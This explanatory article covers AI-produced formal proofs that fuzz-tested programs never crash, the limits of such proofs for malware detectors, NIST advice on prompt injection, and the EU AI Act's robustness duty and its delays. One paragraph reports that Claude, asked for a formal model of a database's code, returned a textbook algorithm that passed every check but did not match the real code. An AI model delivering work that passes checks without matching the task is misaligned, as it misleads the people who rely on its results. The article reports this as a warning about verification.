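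Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 such tests into proofs that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. A small, trusted program checked each proof. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

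A certificate for a malware detector covers a limited number of edits to one file, whereas these proofs cover every possible file up to the size limit. The proofs can cover more mainly because "the program never crashes" is an exact statement about code, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes a program malicious. Cohen's theorem also rules out a detector that is always right.

Proofs can still protect a detector from some attacks. Antivirus software has to read malicious files, and a memory error in the code that reads them might let a file take control of the scanner. A proof can rule out that error, but the model can still classify a malicious file as benign even when the code extracts its features correctly.

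The proofs also depend on a description of the computer. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux, which he believes is the first published.

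Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a valid proof may be about the wrong thing. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a database's code. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples support the warning. Anthropic reduced the risk of proving the wrong thing by working on the compiled code and taking its requirements from existing tests.

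### What official texts require

In NIST's voluntary guide, Vassilev and colleagues explain that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography has, so the evidence for most mitigations is experimental. They advise designers to assume that prompt injection may succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. One of their suggestions is to use several models with different permissions, as CaMeL does.

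The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data and adversarial examples. The article does not specify an error rate or which changes a system must withstand. It mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, but does not require evidence that the backup fails independently of the main system.

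This duty does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most malware detectors and spam filters will probably remain outside it even then. The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, and its list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection.
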